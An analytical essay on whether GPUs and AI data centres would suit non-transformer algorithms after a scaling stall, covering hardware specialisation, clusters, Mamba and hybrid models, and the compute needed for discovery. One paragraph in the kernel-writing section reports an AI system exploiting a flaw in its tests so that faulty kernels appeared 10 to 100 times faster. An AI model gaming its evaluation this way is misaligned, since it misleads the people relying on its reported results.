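Sparse networks are a better fit than their row indicates, because they skip most of the calculations. With one input at a time, a dense layer performs 1 FLOP per byte and a sparse layer about a quarter of that, so the sparse layer finishes first if it leaves out more than three quarters of the connections. With large batches, the dense layer can use the matrix units at full speed. To finish first, a sparse layer confined to the general-purpose units would then have to leave out at least 86% of the connections, and probably far more. Williams and colleagues used 64-bit numbers, and numbers with fewer bits would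 improve the sparse figures somewhat.

For symbolic search, the useful part of the site may be its ordinary processors rather than its GPUs, because ordinary processors run branching programs well. According to NVIDIA, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs also contains 36 ordinary processors with 88 cores each, so a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these GPUs would have about 1.8 million ordinary cores. The H100 GPU also has instructions for dynamic programming, a method that breaks a problem into overlapping parts. NVIDIA claims that, with these instructions, tasks such as comparing DNA sequences run 40 times faster than on ordinary processors.

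### Learning from one stream of experience

A person learns from a single stream of experience as it arrives, and an algorithm modelled on the brain might do the same. It would update its parameters after each input and use the updated parameters to process the next. If it acts in the world, its next input also depends on what it has just done. Such an algorithm can't process 320 inputs together, because the later inputs don't exist yet when it has to process the first.

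Suppose the learner has 10 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers that take up 20 GB. For each update, the chip reads all of them to produce an output, reads them again to work out the corrections, and writes the corrected values back. That moves 60 GB, which takes an H100 about 18 milliseconds, and involves about 60 billion FLOP, which is again 1 FLOP per byte. The learner could therefore make about 55 updates a second. This may be fast enough for a robot operating in real time but far too slow for a developer who wants to fit 30 years of experience into a month.

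At this rate, it would take about 30 H100s to supply the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that Byrnes allows for a human brain, whereas he expects one gaming GPU to be enough. The number of lifetime-length runs a year would fall from 42,000 to about 360. Learners small enough to fit in the GPU's limited on-chip memory would do better, because that memory is faster. On the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, a program that keeps its data in on-chip memory needs about 40 FLOP per byte to run at full speed, compared with 139 for one that uses off-chip memory.

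If researchers run many copies as separate learners, every chip still runs at 0.3% of its peak, but they can try thousands of variants at once, which they need to do in the search phase. If the copies instead share one set of parameters and pool their corrections, the chip uses each parameter it reads for all of them, and about 320 copies could bring an H100 to full speed.

Pooling changes the algorithm, though, because the shared learner averages what 320 separate lives have learned and updates once per round. Each life still runs at the same speed, so a skill that takes a million sequential steps to learn may still take a million rounds. Today's reinforcement learning often pools experience this way successfully, but there is no known way to merge what two brains have learned, and an algorithm close enough to the brain's might have the same limitation.

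### The hardware lottery

Researchers tend to pursue ideas that run well on the machines they have. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gave that name to cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost for a long time is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled large matrix multiplications badly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

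Software can also determine the outcome. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write.

Hooker worries that chips have become more specialised. When she wrote, designing a new chip took two to three years and typically cost $30–80 million, which paid off only if the chip's intended use lasted more than three years. Designers therefore build for models that already have customers. She argues that this makes unusual ideas more expensive to pursue relative to mainstream ones, even as computing overall gets cheaper.

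Hooker's best evidence comes from Paul Barham and Michael Isard, whose 2019 paper complained that machine learning systems were "stuck in a rut". They had studied capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts form a whole. Hooker reports that the design's unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but performance collapsed on GPUs and TPUs. Much of Barham and Isard's complaint was about software. The standard tools get their speed from kernels, low-level programs that experts have tuned for one operation on one kind of chip. A researcher who needs a new operation must either write a kernel or combine existing ones, which can run very slowly.

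The usual reply is that somebody can rewrite a promising algorithm to suit the chip. FlashAttention, for example, calculates the transformer's weighting of other words with far fewer reads and writes to memory, and gives the same answer. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, cites it as a technique that grew out of the way GPUs and TPUs use memory. He thinks the hardware lottery also speeds up progress by concentrating effort on what existing machines can do, but he fears that specialised chips may narrow the field of algorithms too early.

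How well the reply holds depends on the kind of rewriting. FlashAttention doesn't change the mathematics, so nothing is lost. Pooling 320 streams of experience or replacing a sparse network with a dense one changes the algorithm and may remove what made it good. Successful rewrites are also a biased sample, because ideas that nobody managed to rewrite would mostly have been forgotten. Hooker concedes a matching weakness in her own argument, that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Seol (2026) asserts in *The Giant Hippocampus* that GPUs made the transformer an easy choice rather than a principled one. An example of an alternative that did better after equal effort on its software would make this claim more persuasive.

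For reuse, the hardware lottery matters most while researchers are still searching for new algorithms. Leftover GPUs would make it easy to test close variants of today's networks, but would help much less with ideas that rely on scattered memory reads or long chains of sequential steps. Researchers with thousands of ideas to test may first drop the ones that run slowly on these GPUs.

### Chips for narrower jobs

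Companies pay for specialised chips because specialisation brings large gains. Google's first TPU did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as other processors of the time, a figure that Yazdanbakhsh cites. But a specialised chip no longer does some other work well. Nvidia's specifications show its GPUs moving towards this kind of specialisation between the H100 of 2022 and the Rubin of 2026. Lockwood's notes give Rubin's speed on 8-bit integers.

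| Capability | H100 | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit training, TFLOP/s | None | 35,000 | New |
| 8-bit floating point, TFLOP/s | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 times |
| 16-bit (BF16), TFLOP/s | 989 | 4,000 | 4 times |
| 32-bit, general-purpose units, TFLOP/s | 67 | 130 | 1.9 times |
| 64-bit, general-purpose units, TFLOP/s | 34 | 33 | About the same |
| 8-bit integers, trillion operations/s | 1,979 | 250 | One eighth |
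| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7 times |

These differences affect how much usable hardware a stall would leave. One Rubin counts as nearly nine H100s by 8-bit floating-point speed. It is equivalent to fewer than six for algorithms limited by memory, about two for those that need 32-bit numbers on the general-purpose units, and about one for those that need 64-bit numbers. A total in H100-equivalents therefore overstates what such algorithms could use, and the overstatement grows as Rubins make up more of the stock.

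It is unclear whether a new algorithm could work with 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so small corrections are often lost to rounding, and an algorithm that learns through many tiny corrections may need higher precision. Software can emulate higher precision by combining less precise operations. Lockwood's page on Rubin lists 200 TFLOP/s for emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication, six times what the chip's 64-bit units can do, but this emulation only helps with matrix multiplication.

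Existing programs also gain less from a new chip than the advertised speedup. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, the blogger chuanli11 (2026) guesses that most unmodified programs would run 1.5 to 2 times faster on a Rubin rack than on its predecessor. Nvidia claims up to 3.5 times for training that uses its 4-bit format. An experimental algorithm would start out closer to the blogger's estimate.

Some chips can't be used for training. Groq, a chip designer, built its processors to run finished models quickly, and they don't do training, according to the essayist Gwern in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*. In 2026 NVIDIA began offering racks of Groq 3 chips alongside Rubin to speed up inference. After a stall, these could run the language models still in use and so free some GPUs for other work, but they couldn't train a new kind of model. Etched, a startup, has a more specialized chip that runs only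 transformers, so it would be useless if the next approach used another architecture.

Despite its name, the H100's "Transformer Engine" is a system for using 8-bit numbers in matrix multiplication, and it speeds up other networks too. GPUs and TPUs, which can both train new models, still make up most of the world's stock of AI chips. The longer language models stay profitable, though, the more reason companies have to buy chips that work only for language models. But Yazdanbakhsh points out that models now change every few months, so a chip that fits one design too closely may be out of date soon after it arrives. This gives buyers a reason to pay for flexibility even if they don't expect scaling to stall.

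### From chips to clusters

Clusters have the same memory problem on a larger scale. According to NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin GPU exchanges data with its own memory at 19.2 TB/s, with the other 71 GPUs in its rack at 3 TB/s, and with other racks at 0.45 TB/s. Each of these connections is six or seven times slower than the one before, so programs have to do a lot of calculation between exchanges.

Language-model training is spread over many chips mainly through data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch, and after every step the groups combine their corrections to the model's weights. The batch must be large enough to give every copy hundreds of inputs. An algorithm that can't use large batches therefore wastes most of each chip's capacity and can't spread over many chips.

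Gwern considers how a site with a million GPUs would fare if training methods changed. If training came to consist mostly of search, with many branches that hardly need to communicate, the owner would have paid perhaps 20% too much to put everything in one place, which is a tolerable loss. But training could also become serial, so that each step had to wait for the one before. Gwern suggests this might happen, for example, with an architecture that can't process a passage all at once, or a method that learns from a few carefully chosen examples instead of huge random batches.

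In the serial case, a single run might use a few dozen GPUs, or a hundred. Adding more would slow it down because of communication time, so the rest of the site could not help. The best machine would be one very fast chip. Gwern names Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate, and imagines one that completes each step 50 times faster than a GPU. A rival with GPUs would then need 25 years to match half a year of training. The factor of 50 is an illustration. The nearest real figure comes from Cerebras's marketing, which reports a speed-up of over 70 times against a cluster of ordinary processors on a scientific computing problem. Gwern puts the chance of a serial shift below 25%, and thinks a company spending $100 billion should put at least $100 million into insurance against it.

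Even then, the site would be valuable in the search phase. A million GPUs divided into groups of a hundred could run 10,000 serial experiments at once. Only the scale-up would stall, because the winning experiment could not use the other 9,999 groups.

A milder possibility is that developers stop needing enormous sites even for the present kind of AI. In his May talk *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) argues that this has already happened. He reads the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 as an expensive lesson about very large models, and infers that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older machine. He thinks Microsoft and Amazon still opened giant sites mostly because of sunk costs. Microsoft first bought land for its Wisconsin site in 2023, when GPT-4 had just made scaling look like the way to improve AI.

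Lockwood also looked at data from a couple of dozen production training runs. Developers seemed to prefer training medium-sized models for hours or days on medium-sized clusters to training large ones for months. Short runs are easier on the engineers who must monitor them around the clock, and a model that is going to fail does so within hours. Using more GPUs for less time needn't raise the total cost, since a job that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000.

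The evidence is thin. He describes the talk as a mix of fact, extrapolation and opinion, and he bases his inference about the reasoning model largely on the absence of announcements. The two dozen runs may not include any of the biggest ones. GPT-6 Astra's record compute shows that very large runs continue, but it doesn't prove that the work happened at one site.

If he is right, a successor might not need a giant site either, and more owners could help scale it up. An owner can divide a large site into medium-sized clusters within days. Joining distant clusters into one machine is much harder because the links between them are slow, so giant sites would be easier to adapt after a stall than smaller, scattered ones.

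## Measured performance of other algorithms on the same GPUs

The performance limits calculated from a chip's specifications apply to an algorithm as first written, but its inventors may then rearrange the calculation so that it runs well on a GPU. Several groups have measured how far this can go by training an alternative and a transformer on the same text and comparing their speed and quality. Most of these alternatives replace only attention, the step in which a transformer weighs the earlier words of a text, and keep next-word prediction and backpropagation. Experiments that change how the model learns are much rarer, although a stall in scaling might well require such a change.

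### How Mamba's recurrence became fast

Attention compares every word with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, called a state, and updates it after each word. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but each update can't start until the previous one has finished.

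Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built a language model around a recurrence that, in simplified form, looks like this:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here hₜ is the state after word t, uₜ is what the word contributes, and aₜ sets how much of the old state is kept. Earlier models of this family, called state-space models, used the same a for every word, so a program could process a whole text at once as a convolution, which GPUs do quickly. Mamba calculates aₜ from the word itself, so it can keep a name and discard a filler word. This change raised accuracy from 18% to 97% in a test of copying certain items scattered among irrelevant ones, but it also meant that the text could no longer be processed as a convolution.

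The steps still don't have to run one at a time, because two updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form:

hₜ₊₁ = (aₜ₊₁aₜ)hₜ₋₁ + (aₜ₊₁uₜ + uₜ₊₁)

Suppose every a is 0.5, the state starts at 0 and the four inputs are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Updating one input at a time gives states of 8, 8, 6 and 4. The chip can also merge the first two updates into "multiply by 0.25 and add 8" and, at the same time, the last two into "multiply by 0.25 and add 2". Applying the two merged updates in order gives 0.25 × 8 + 2 = 4, the same answer in two rounds instead of four.

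This method is called a parallel scan. *SSM-RDU* (2025), a paper on chip design, reports that an efficient version takes 2 log₂N rounds and 2N operations for a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words). For 8,192 tokens, it takes 26 rounds instead of 8,192 but does about twice as much arithmetic.

Memory was the other obstacle, because the states in Gu and Dao's speed tests took up 16 times as much space as the inputs, and a standard program writes them all to the GPU's main memory and reads them back. Gu and Dao wrote a single kernel that loads the inputs into the small, fast memory on the chip, does the whole scan there and writes out only the results. In training, it recalculates the states instead of storing them. The kernel ran as much as 20 to 40 times faster than a standard scan in PyTorch, and it was faster than FlashAttention-2, a highly tuned attention kernel, on texts longer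 than about 2,000 tokens.

It still left the GPU's matrix units idle, because merging updates isn't matrix multiplication, as *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains. Five months after the first paper, Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, found a way to use them. They simplified the recurrence so that all the numbers in one section of the state fade at the same rate. The layer's output is then the product of its inputs and one large triangular matrix, which a program can calculate in blocks:

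1. Split the text into chunks of, say, 64 tokens, and calculate each chunk's outputs as if nothing came before it. This is a matrix multiplication much like attention, and it is cheap because the chunks are short.
2. Use another matrix multiplication to find the state in which each chunk would end if it started from zero.
3. Run a scan over these end states to carry information from chunk to chunk. For 8,192 tokens, the scan covers only 128 chunks.
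4. Use a last matrix multiplication to add the effect of the state that enters each chunk.

| Version | How the program calculates the layer | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch scan | Parallel scan, with states in main memory | Baseline |
| Mamba, December 2023 | Parallel scan in on-chip memory | Up to 20–40 times the baseline |
| Mamba-2, May 2024 | Matrix products within chunks and a short scan between them | 2–8 times Mamba's |

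Multiplying the two gains suggests a total gain of 40 to 320 times. This estimate is very rough because the tests differed, and it applies to one kind of layer rather than a whole model. Mamba-2 became faster than FlashAttention-2 at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000.

Moving the scan into on-chip memory left the mathematics unchanged, but switching to matrix products altered it. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power for faster training, and performs worse than the original when both need the same resources to run. Dao had also led the development of FlashAttention, and few other groups could have made these fixes so quickly.

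Software also mattered at the cluster level. Dao and Gu called the ecosystem built for transformers a major obstacle to new architectures. They rearranged Mamba's layers so that an existing method of splitting a layer across GPUs needed half as many synchronisation pauses. The existing tools carried over, as Byrnes expected in his dispute with titotal, but only after the researchers altered the new model to suit them.

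### Mixing attention with recurrence

A recurrent model has to compress everything it has read into its state. For a text of 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer in one 7-billion-parameter design stores 512 MiB, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design related to Mamba, stores about 1 MiB. Recurrent models are therefore worse than attention models at looking up details from earlier in a text. Developers now usually combine the two kinds of layer, often with three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

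Three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 come close to a fair test. Lahoti and colleagues trained purely recurrent models and a transformer by the same procedure. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer, with Gated DeltaNet. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese developer Moonshot made a similar replacement with their own recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention. In the table below, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version.

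| Comparison | Parameters and training text | Speed | Quality against the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahoti and colleagues, recurrent only | 1.5 billion; 100 billion tokens | Training kernels for the best version take twice as long as for the basic Mamba-3 | 57.6% average accuracy against 55.4% |
| Merrill and colleagues, hybrid | 7 billion; up to 6 trillion tokens | Slightly faster than the transformer in early training tests | Same MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens, same prediction error with 35% fewer |
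| *Kimi Linear*, hybrid | 48 billion, with 3 billion in use for any one token; 1.4 trillion tokens | Level with the transformer when reading 4,000–16,000 tokens, 2.9 times as fast at 1 million | 51.0 against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro |

The gains in quality are modest. Lahoti and colleagues also report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). The transformer scored 10.51, Mamba-2 10.47, Gated DeltaNet 10.45 and the best Mamba-3 10.24. Under the scaling law described earlier, the transformer would need about 25% more compute to match the best Mamba-3.

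That version of Mamba-3 was designed to suit the hardware. When a Mamba model generates text, it does only about 2.5 FLOP for each byte it reads from memory, while an H100 must do 295 per byte to run at full speed. Lahoti and colleagues therefore had the model do up to four times as much arithmetic on each state it reads, which barely slows generation because the matrix units would otherwise be idle.

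Merrill and colleagues made a few small changes to the training settings, so their large comparison isn't perfectly controlled. After pretraining, the hybrid scored 17.1 on code to Olmo 3's 19.6, though it moved slightly ahead after the next stage of training. The Moonshot comparison, if anything, favours the transformer, because the team carefully tuned the settings for the transformer in its scaling tests and then used them unchanged for the hybrid. Even so, the transformer needed about 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same error.

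It is unclear whether such savings grow with scale. Merrill and colleagues project that a hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The curves fitted in *Kimi Linear* point the other way:

transformer error = 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)

hybrid error = 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

C is compute in petaFLOP/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The transformer's error falls slightly faster, so the curves would meet at around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. A small change in either exponent would move that point a long way, and neither projection deserves much weight.

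Developers have since tried hybrids at full size. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, nine months after *Kimi Linear*. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as "essentially a scaled-up production version" of the earlier model. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, and Moonshot kept all 69 in a November update. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat every other model in Moonshot's tests. It also reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, but that figure reflects all the changes to the design and the data combined.

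The largest Qwen3.5 model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters and also uses full attention in only some of its layers (15 of 60), according to a survey in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

K3 is the best example so far of a fast scale-up. Its developer, which already had large clusters and the software to run them, took a new kind of layer from a 48-billion-parameter experiment to a model nearly 60 times that size in nine months. But a quarter of the layers still used attention, and the developer trained the model by the same procedure as before. Developers would have to rebuild more for a more radical successor.

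Hybrids also seem to increase the compute needed for the search phase, which makes plentiful hardware useful. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared several recurrent designs at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Gated DeltaNet did best on its own at the smaller size, but a hybrid built on another design, HGRN2, beat it by 1.2 percentage points. A lab therefore has to test combinations, including different proportions of each layer, rather than test parts separately and assemble the winners. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that seven recurrent layers for each attention layer worked well at large compute budgets, while Moonshot's experiments favoured three.

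### Recurrent networks further from attention

The LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, dominated language processing before the transformer. *xLSTM* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2024) updated it with two kinds of memory cell. Cells of the first kind are independent enough for a program to process a whole text in parallel, while cells of the second kind depend on one another's previous outputs, so the program must go step by step. The team's first kernels for the parallel kind ran about four times slower than FlashAttention, but a later set ran faster than it. The team used only the parallel kind in a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 2.3 trillion tokens.

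RWKV-7, from 2025, is another recurrent design. Its developers trained versions with up to 2.9 billion parameters on 3.1 trillion tokens, and the largest roughly matched the best English models of its size. The other models were trained on different and often much larger datasets, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

A parallel scan works for Mamba because its recurrence is linear, so two updates can be combined into one. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which prevents their updates from being combined this way. *ParaRNN* (Danieli et al., 2025) treats all the steps as one large system of equations. The program guesses every state at once, checks how far the guesses are from satisfying the equations, and corrects them all together. Each round of corrections is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can compute it. This was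 up to 665 times faster than computing the states one at a time, and 7-billion-parameter networks trained this way reached a perplexity similar to that of transformers and Mamba-2 models of the same size. The method required simplifying the networks so that the numbers in the state interact less within each step.

The 0.3% ceiling for a recurrent network on a single sequence applies only if the program computes the steps in order. *ParaRNN* and Mamba compute them in parallel, which is possible because the whole training text is available before training begins. A learner with a single stream of experience doesn't have its data in advance, so these methods would not help it.

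### Text diffusion

A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden words, and it writes by filling in a whole passage over several rounds instead of producing one word after another. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. Training took about 130,000 GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

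LLaDA's training run took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. At the H800's peak of 989 TFLOP/s, 130,000 GPU-hours would allow 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the run achieved about 24% of peak. That is lower than the 40% assumed elsewhere, but the hardware still suits LLaDA reasonably well, which is unsurprising because its network is a transformer.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers found that this kind of diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute as next-word prediction to predict text equally well. LLaDA nevertheless kept pace with their own next-word models on six benchmarks, at compute budgets of up to 10²³ FLOP. Any extra operations were due to the learning method, so a better chip would not eliminate them.

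### Evolution strategies and spiking networks

Evolution strategies train a network without backpropagation by making many slightly altered copies, scoring each one, and moving the parameters towards the alterations that scored best. Reading each copy's parameters separately can limit a GPU to 0.3% of its peak performance.

EGGROLL, a method introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), generates each alteration from fewer random numbers. An ordinary alteration to a layer of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers consists of 67 million random numbers. EGGROLL's simplest version uses two random lists of 8,192 numbers and multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other. The GPU can then multiply the shared parameters by the inputs of all the copies together, and correct the result for each copy with little extra computation. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), this lets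 it evaluate very large populations at close to the speed of ordinary inference. A single alteration can change the layer in only a limited set of ways, but the sum of more than 8,192 of them can change it in any direction.

The shortcut adds little noise. For a layer of m by n numbers, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* gives the noise factor with ordinary alterations as mn + 1, and the simplest version adds 2(m + n + 1). In the example, that adds about 33,000 to 67 million, or 0.05%. But the noise already present without the shortcut is the main weakness of evolution strategies. The more parameters there are, the less information each score gives about how to change any of them, so a network can learn slowly even when the GPU is fully busy. EGGROLL performs well in the later stages of training language models, after backpropagation has done most of the training.

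*SpikingBrain* (2025) describes two of the largest brain-inspired models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, whose units send spikes. The team trained them on hundreds of GPUs made by the Chinese company MetaX. The models matched many open transformers while using less than 2% as much training data. They needed so little because the team converted an existing language model and trained it further, so most of their knowledge came from ordinary deep learning.

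*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model starts answering a 4-million-token input more than 100 times sooner, but one would expect that speedup from replacing attention with a recurrence on such a long text. The paper's 40-fold energy saving is theoretical. To achieve it, a chip would have to skip the units that send no spike, which GPUs do badly. SpikingBrain is good evidence that people can train large models on chips other than Nvidia's, but it provides very little evidence about whether a network that learned from scratch through spikes would run well on those chips or on Nvidia's.

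### A bad fit and its repair

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies an adjustable curve to its input instead of multiplying it by a number, as an ordinary network does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *KAN*, hoping for greater accuracy with fewer parameters and results that scientists could read more easily. But a GPU has to calculate each curve separately, and the networks usually trained about ten times slower than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters.

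Other researchers then built a version for transformers in which groups of connections share a curve, which brought the FLOP count down to about that of a normal transformer. When Raffel and Chen (2025) timed it for *FlashKAT*, it still trained 123 times slower than a normal transformer. They traced the delay to memory. During training, thousands of threads were adding small corrections to the same few numbers and had to wait for one another. Their rewritten kernel combined the corrections on the chip before adding them to those numbers, which made training 86.5 times faster. If both figures apply to the same model, it ended up about 1.4 times slower than a normal transformer.

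The mathematics had not changed, so the 123-fold slowdown came entirely from the software. A researcher in the search phase who tried this design with the original kernel would have had good reason to drop it.

### AI systems that write kernels

Kernels take scarce experts weeks to write, and AI systems may greatly reduce that work. In the first broad measurements, *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the best language models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of 250 tasks. Later that year, Google DeepMind reported better results from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the best. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%, and it sped up one version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind said the work took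 days instead of weeks.

These results probably understate the benefit for a new algorithm. Experts had already tuned most of the kernels that the AI systems competed against, whereas a new operation usually starts with a slow program assembled from standard parts. Gu and Dao's gain of 20 to 40 times came from improving on such a program, and a competent kernel might have achieved much of it. The models tested in *KernelBench* are also nearly two years old, and newer models are far better at programming. Those newer models would still be available for this work if scaling stalled.

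Speed measurements can mislead when an AI system is optimised for them. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its system had made some operations 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon found that some of the kernels (GPU programs) it produced didn't do the calculation properly, and the company admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in its tests. Such errors would be especially awkward in a search for new algorithms, because nobody yet knows what results a correct program should give.

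Easier kernel writing would have been enough to make the Kolmogorov–Arnold transformer practical, but Mamba-2 also required someone to notice that a simplified recurrence was equivalent to a matrix product. AI systems may find such equivalences too, but benchmarks that only measure how much they can speed up a fixed calculation don't test this ability.

### What the published record leaves out

Algorithms that run badly on GPUs rarely get far enough for anyone to publish a large comparison. Gu and Dao's *Mamba*, for example, omits results for two other recurrent designs, RWKV and RetNet, on texts of 8,000 tokens because the available code either ran out of memory or needed an unrealistic amount of computation. RWKV had enough supporters to survive this, but a design developed by a single graduate student might not have.

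Researchers often made the algorithms in published measurements less general so that they would run faster. Mamba-2 has a simpler recurrence than Mamba, and the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM has no step-by-step cells. Kimi Delta Attention restricts a more general update, which roughly doubled the speed of its kernel, according to *Kimi Linear*. Published measurements therefore overstate how well a typical new idea would run, by an unknown amount because nobody has counted the failures.

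This bias matters less for the scale-up phase, because any algorithm that gets that far will have gone through much the same selection as Mamba or Kimi Linear. Their speeds are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast such an algorithm would run.

An algorithm could also be so good that a lab would scale it up even if it ran very inefficiently on GPUs. A large stock of chips can make up for the inefficiency if the algorithm needs little compute to begin with. The human-level system that Byrnes imagines would take two months to train on ten H100s at 40% of peak speed. At 0.4%, training it in the same time would take 1,000 H100s and cost about $3 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Labs with a million H100-equivalents could easily afford that, provided the algorithm could use 1,000 chips at once.

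### Whether similar results point to a shared limit

Transformers, recurrent models and hybrids reach very similar quality when trained on the same text. This may be because something they share, such as the training text or next-word prediction, limits them all. If so, a different architecture would not end a stall in scaling.

Merrill and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They trained transformers, recurrent models and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the same formula to each:

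error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The exponents α and β, which set how fast error falls as parameters and tokens increase, did not differ significantly between architectures. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the only clear difference was in B, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The lower B means the hybrid needs less text to reach a given error, but there is no sign that it improves faster with scale or would end up with a lower error.

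This is weaker support for a shared limit than it seems. Each fit uses only 35 measurements, and the estimates of α ranged from 0.183 for the recurrent model to 0.252 for the transformer. The study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The architectures are also closely related. Dao and Gu proved that a large class of state-space models and a form of attention are the same calculation done in two orders, so it would be odd if they learned very differently. Similar results among these architectures are poor evidence about an algorithm that has little in common with any of them.

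The architectures do differ sharply on some tasks. In small tests by Merrill and colleagues, the transformer failed to track a value through a long series of changes, and the purely recurrent model failed to recall items from long lists. The hybrid solved both kinds of task, and a third that combined them, almost perfectly. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) reports a related theoretical result, that even exponentially more recurrent layers add only marginally to what a model with a few full attention layers can do. Ordinary text may rarely require these abilities, so average scores could hide differences that matter for other work.

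Even so, these savings are small compared with the growth in compute. Compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so the largest saving that Merrill and colleagues project, 1.9 times, equals about five months of growth, and the 1.16 times measured for Kimi Linear equals about five weeks. If language models stalled because extra compute had stopped making them more useful, an architecture that only saved compute would not help much either.

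## How much compute it takes to find a better algorithm

Leftover chips would speed up the search for a new approach only if a lack of compute is limiting it. Researchers made two of the most important discoveries in deep learning, including the transformer, on a handful of GPUs, which suggests that compute isn't the limit. But most of the transformer's benefit appeared only after developers trained far larger models, and other good ideas may also look unremarkable until somebody tests them at that size.

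### Discoveries made on a few GPUs

AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming GPUs in 2012. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 used one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia GPU. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts the total for all the training runs in the transformer paper, including those that tested which parts of the design mattered, at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could do that in 28 hours, for about $56 at $2 an hour.

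Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), used both examples in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that research takes some compute, but that he saw no clear reason why it should take the very largest amounts. In the 1990s, he said, people with good ideas lacked the compute to build demonstrations large enough to convince anyone. He thinks computers are now so powerful that ideas are scarcer than compute, and that there are more AI companies than ideas. He has an interest in this being true, because SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than its biggest rivals. He argued that those rivals spend much of their compute on serving users and split the rest among many projects.

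Patel objected that the transformer didn't become famous straight away, and that researchers adopted it as tests with increasing compute confirmed that it worked. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would tell the next transformer from an idea that fails at larger scale. Sutskever said SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else, but he didn't describe a test that would do so.

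Barnett's study covers many more discoveries. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s or fewer. A similar share took no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter took hardly any operations, because researchers only had to show that a faster program gave the same answer. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among GPUs, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

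Barnett counted only published experiments on successful innovations. He left out failed projects, the earlier work that each innovation built on, and most later tests at larger scale. But the transformer experiments would cost so little to run today that even a large correction would leave the total small. If 1,000 projects of the same size had failed for each success, running them all would cost about $56,000.

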